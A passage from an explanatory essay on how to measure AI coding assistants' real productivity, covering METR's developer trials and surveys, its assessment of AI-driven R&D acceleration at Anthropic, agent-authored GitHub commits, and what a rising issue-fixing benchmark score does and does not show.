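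The later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

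For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those last three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 were likely faster with AI than those in the first trial. It calls its data only very weak evidence for how much faster. It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent was working, couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some also reported that the finished work differed in code quality, or in how much testing and documentation it included. If a developer finishes a task faster with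 AI but without writing tests, the measured time saving leaves out work that somebody may have to do later.

Other ways of running such a trial also have drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would make the tasks more like a benchmark's. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to the group with or without AI would stop developers from holding tasks back, but even fewer would agree to join the group without it.

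Surveys are much cheaper to run. In one published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about the increase in speed and the increase in the value of the work. This distinction is useful because an engineer who fixes old minor bugs in half the time is working twice as fast but may have added little value. But METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### Newer evidence on output

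METR has since studied a whole organisation. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. The team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing staff surveys and internal results, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and they are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

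This is the strongest recent evidence that AI increases what a technical organisation produces, and it covers much more than how quickly someone closes an issue. But the estimate is uncertain: it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

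More importantly for coding benchmarks, output was itself measured by benchmark scores. Anthropic's product is better models, so a faster rise in their scores is a real result for the company. But it doesn't measure how many features its engineers delivered, how often those features failed in service or how much work they took to maintain. If the benchmarks leave out operations and design, a measure of progress based on them does too.

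Records from live projects are closer to delivery, but they are hard to interpret. METR reports that by February 2026 Claude Code was the author of about 4% of the commits on GitHub. That is a very large amount of code, though not all of it was accepted, and it shows that people find the tool useful. But a commit may add a feature or correct the previous commit, and merged agent changes in popular projects were more likely than human ones to need a later fix. A direct study of delivery would follow requests until the software had been in use for some time and compare similar teams with and without agents.

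### Three claims about one score

Suppose a company announces that its new model resolves 90% of the tasks on an issue-fixing benchmark, up from 40% for its last model. People could interpret this in at least three ways.

The first claim is that the model is better at resolving written issues in projects like those in the benchmark. A 50-point rise is very good evidence for that if the tests are sound and the model hasn't been exposed to the fixes. A one-point lead over a rival is much weaker evidence, because a different scaffold or a second run could reverse it. Companies could also make the claim more exact than they usually do by naming the languages, the size of the changes and how the benchmark graded them.

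The second is that the model is better at coding in general. The same rise in score supports this if the two models are a generation apart and the company has improved its training broadly, since scores on different tasks have tended to rise together. It is much weaker evidence if the company fine-tuned the model on thousands of similar issues. Announcements rarely include enough detail to tell these cases apart, so the best check is to use several different tests, preferably including some the company didn't know about. Berndt and colleagues would also want evidence that the tasks and the grading cover the ability claimed.

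Shibaev and colleagues want researchers who publish a new training method to test it on a suite of varied tasks and report which skills it transfers to. They compare this to psychology, where testers estimate an ability from a battery of partly related tests. The approach first requires a list of the skills that make up coding, which they only sketch. They also respond to the objection that the field corrects itself, as it did when SWE-bench took over from HumanEval. They argue that this correction is slow, because researchers were raising concerns about leaks and weak tests in SWE-bench in 2024, but it was still the most popular benchmark of its kind when Shibaev and colleagues wrote. The objection is somewhat stronger now that the leading companies have dropped SWE-bench Verified, though most of its replacements still score new code and bug fixes.

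The third claim is that engineers with this model will deliver more working software. Even a high benchmark score can't establish this on its own. It is a reason to expect the model to save time on part of the work, and the speed-up formula gives a rough idea of how much it could save. Whether a team saves that time depends on its reviewers, its release process and how much of its week it spends on issues. JetBrains advises developers to try several models on their own daily tasks, which it thinks may be more informative than a rigorous benchmark of work they never do. For the library's team, a fair trial would include a vague request from a librarian, a review, a release, and a check a few months later on whether members were still getting one message at ten o'clock.
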